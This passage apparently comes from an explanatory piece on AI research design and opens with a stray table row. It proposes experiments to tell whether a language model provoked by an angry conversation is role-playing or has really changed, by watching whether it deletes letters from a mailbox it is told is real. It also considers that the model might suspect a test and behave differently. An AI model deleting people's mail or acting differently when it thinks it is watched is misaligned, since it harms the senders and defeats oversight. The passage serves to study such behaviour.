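| Pattern in the output | Probably sorts the letters properly | Probably sorts the letters properly |

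Researchers could best distinguish role-play from a real change in the model by observing what it does once the fiction is over. After either conversation, they could tell the model that any role-play has ended and that the mailbox is real. In other runs, they would present the same mailbox as the next scene in a story. They would keep copies of all the letters and block any message to the protester so that nobody is harmed.

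If the model deletes letters only in the story, it is role-playing. If it also deletes them from the real mailbox, and does so more often than after a calm conversation of the same length, the angry conversation has changed its conduct. The change might last only while that conversation remains in the context. A model could also suspect a test and treat the "real" mailbox as another fiction, so the researchers would have to check its written reasoning for such suspicions.

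Deleting letters would not show that the model had settled on an enemy, but the researchers could test for this with a method borrowed from the game of 20 questions. After a conversation that never mentioned individual councillors, they would give the model a list of them and ask whom it blamed most. They would regenerate the answer a hundred times, with the names in a new order each time. A model that was improvising an angry citizen should blame many different people. If it nearly always chose the same one, that councillor's description might just sound guiltier than the rest. To check, the researchers would have to give a second model the same transcript and list and see whether it chose the same person.
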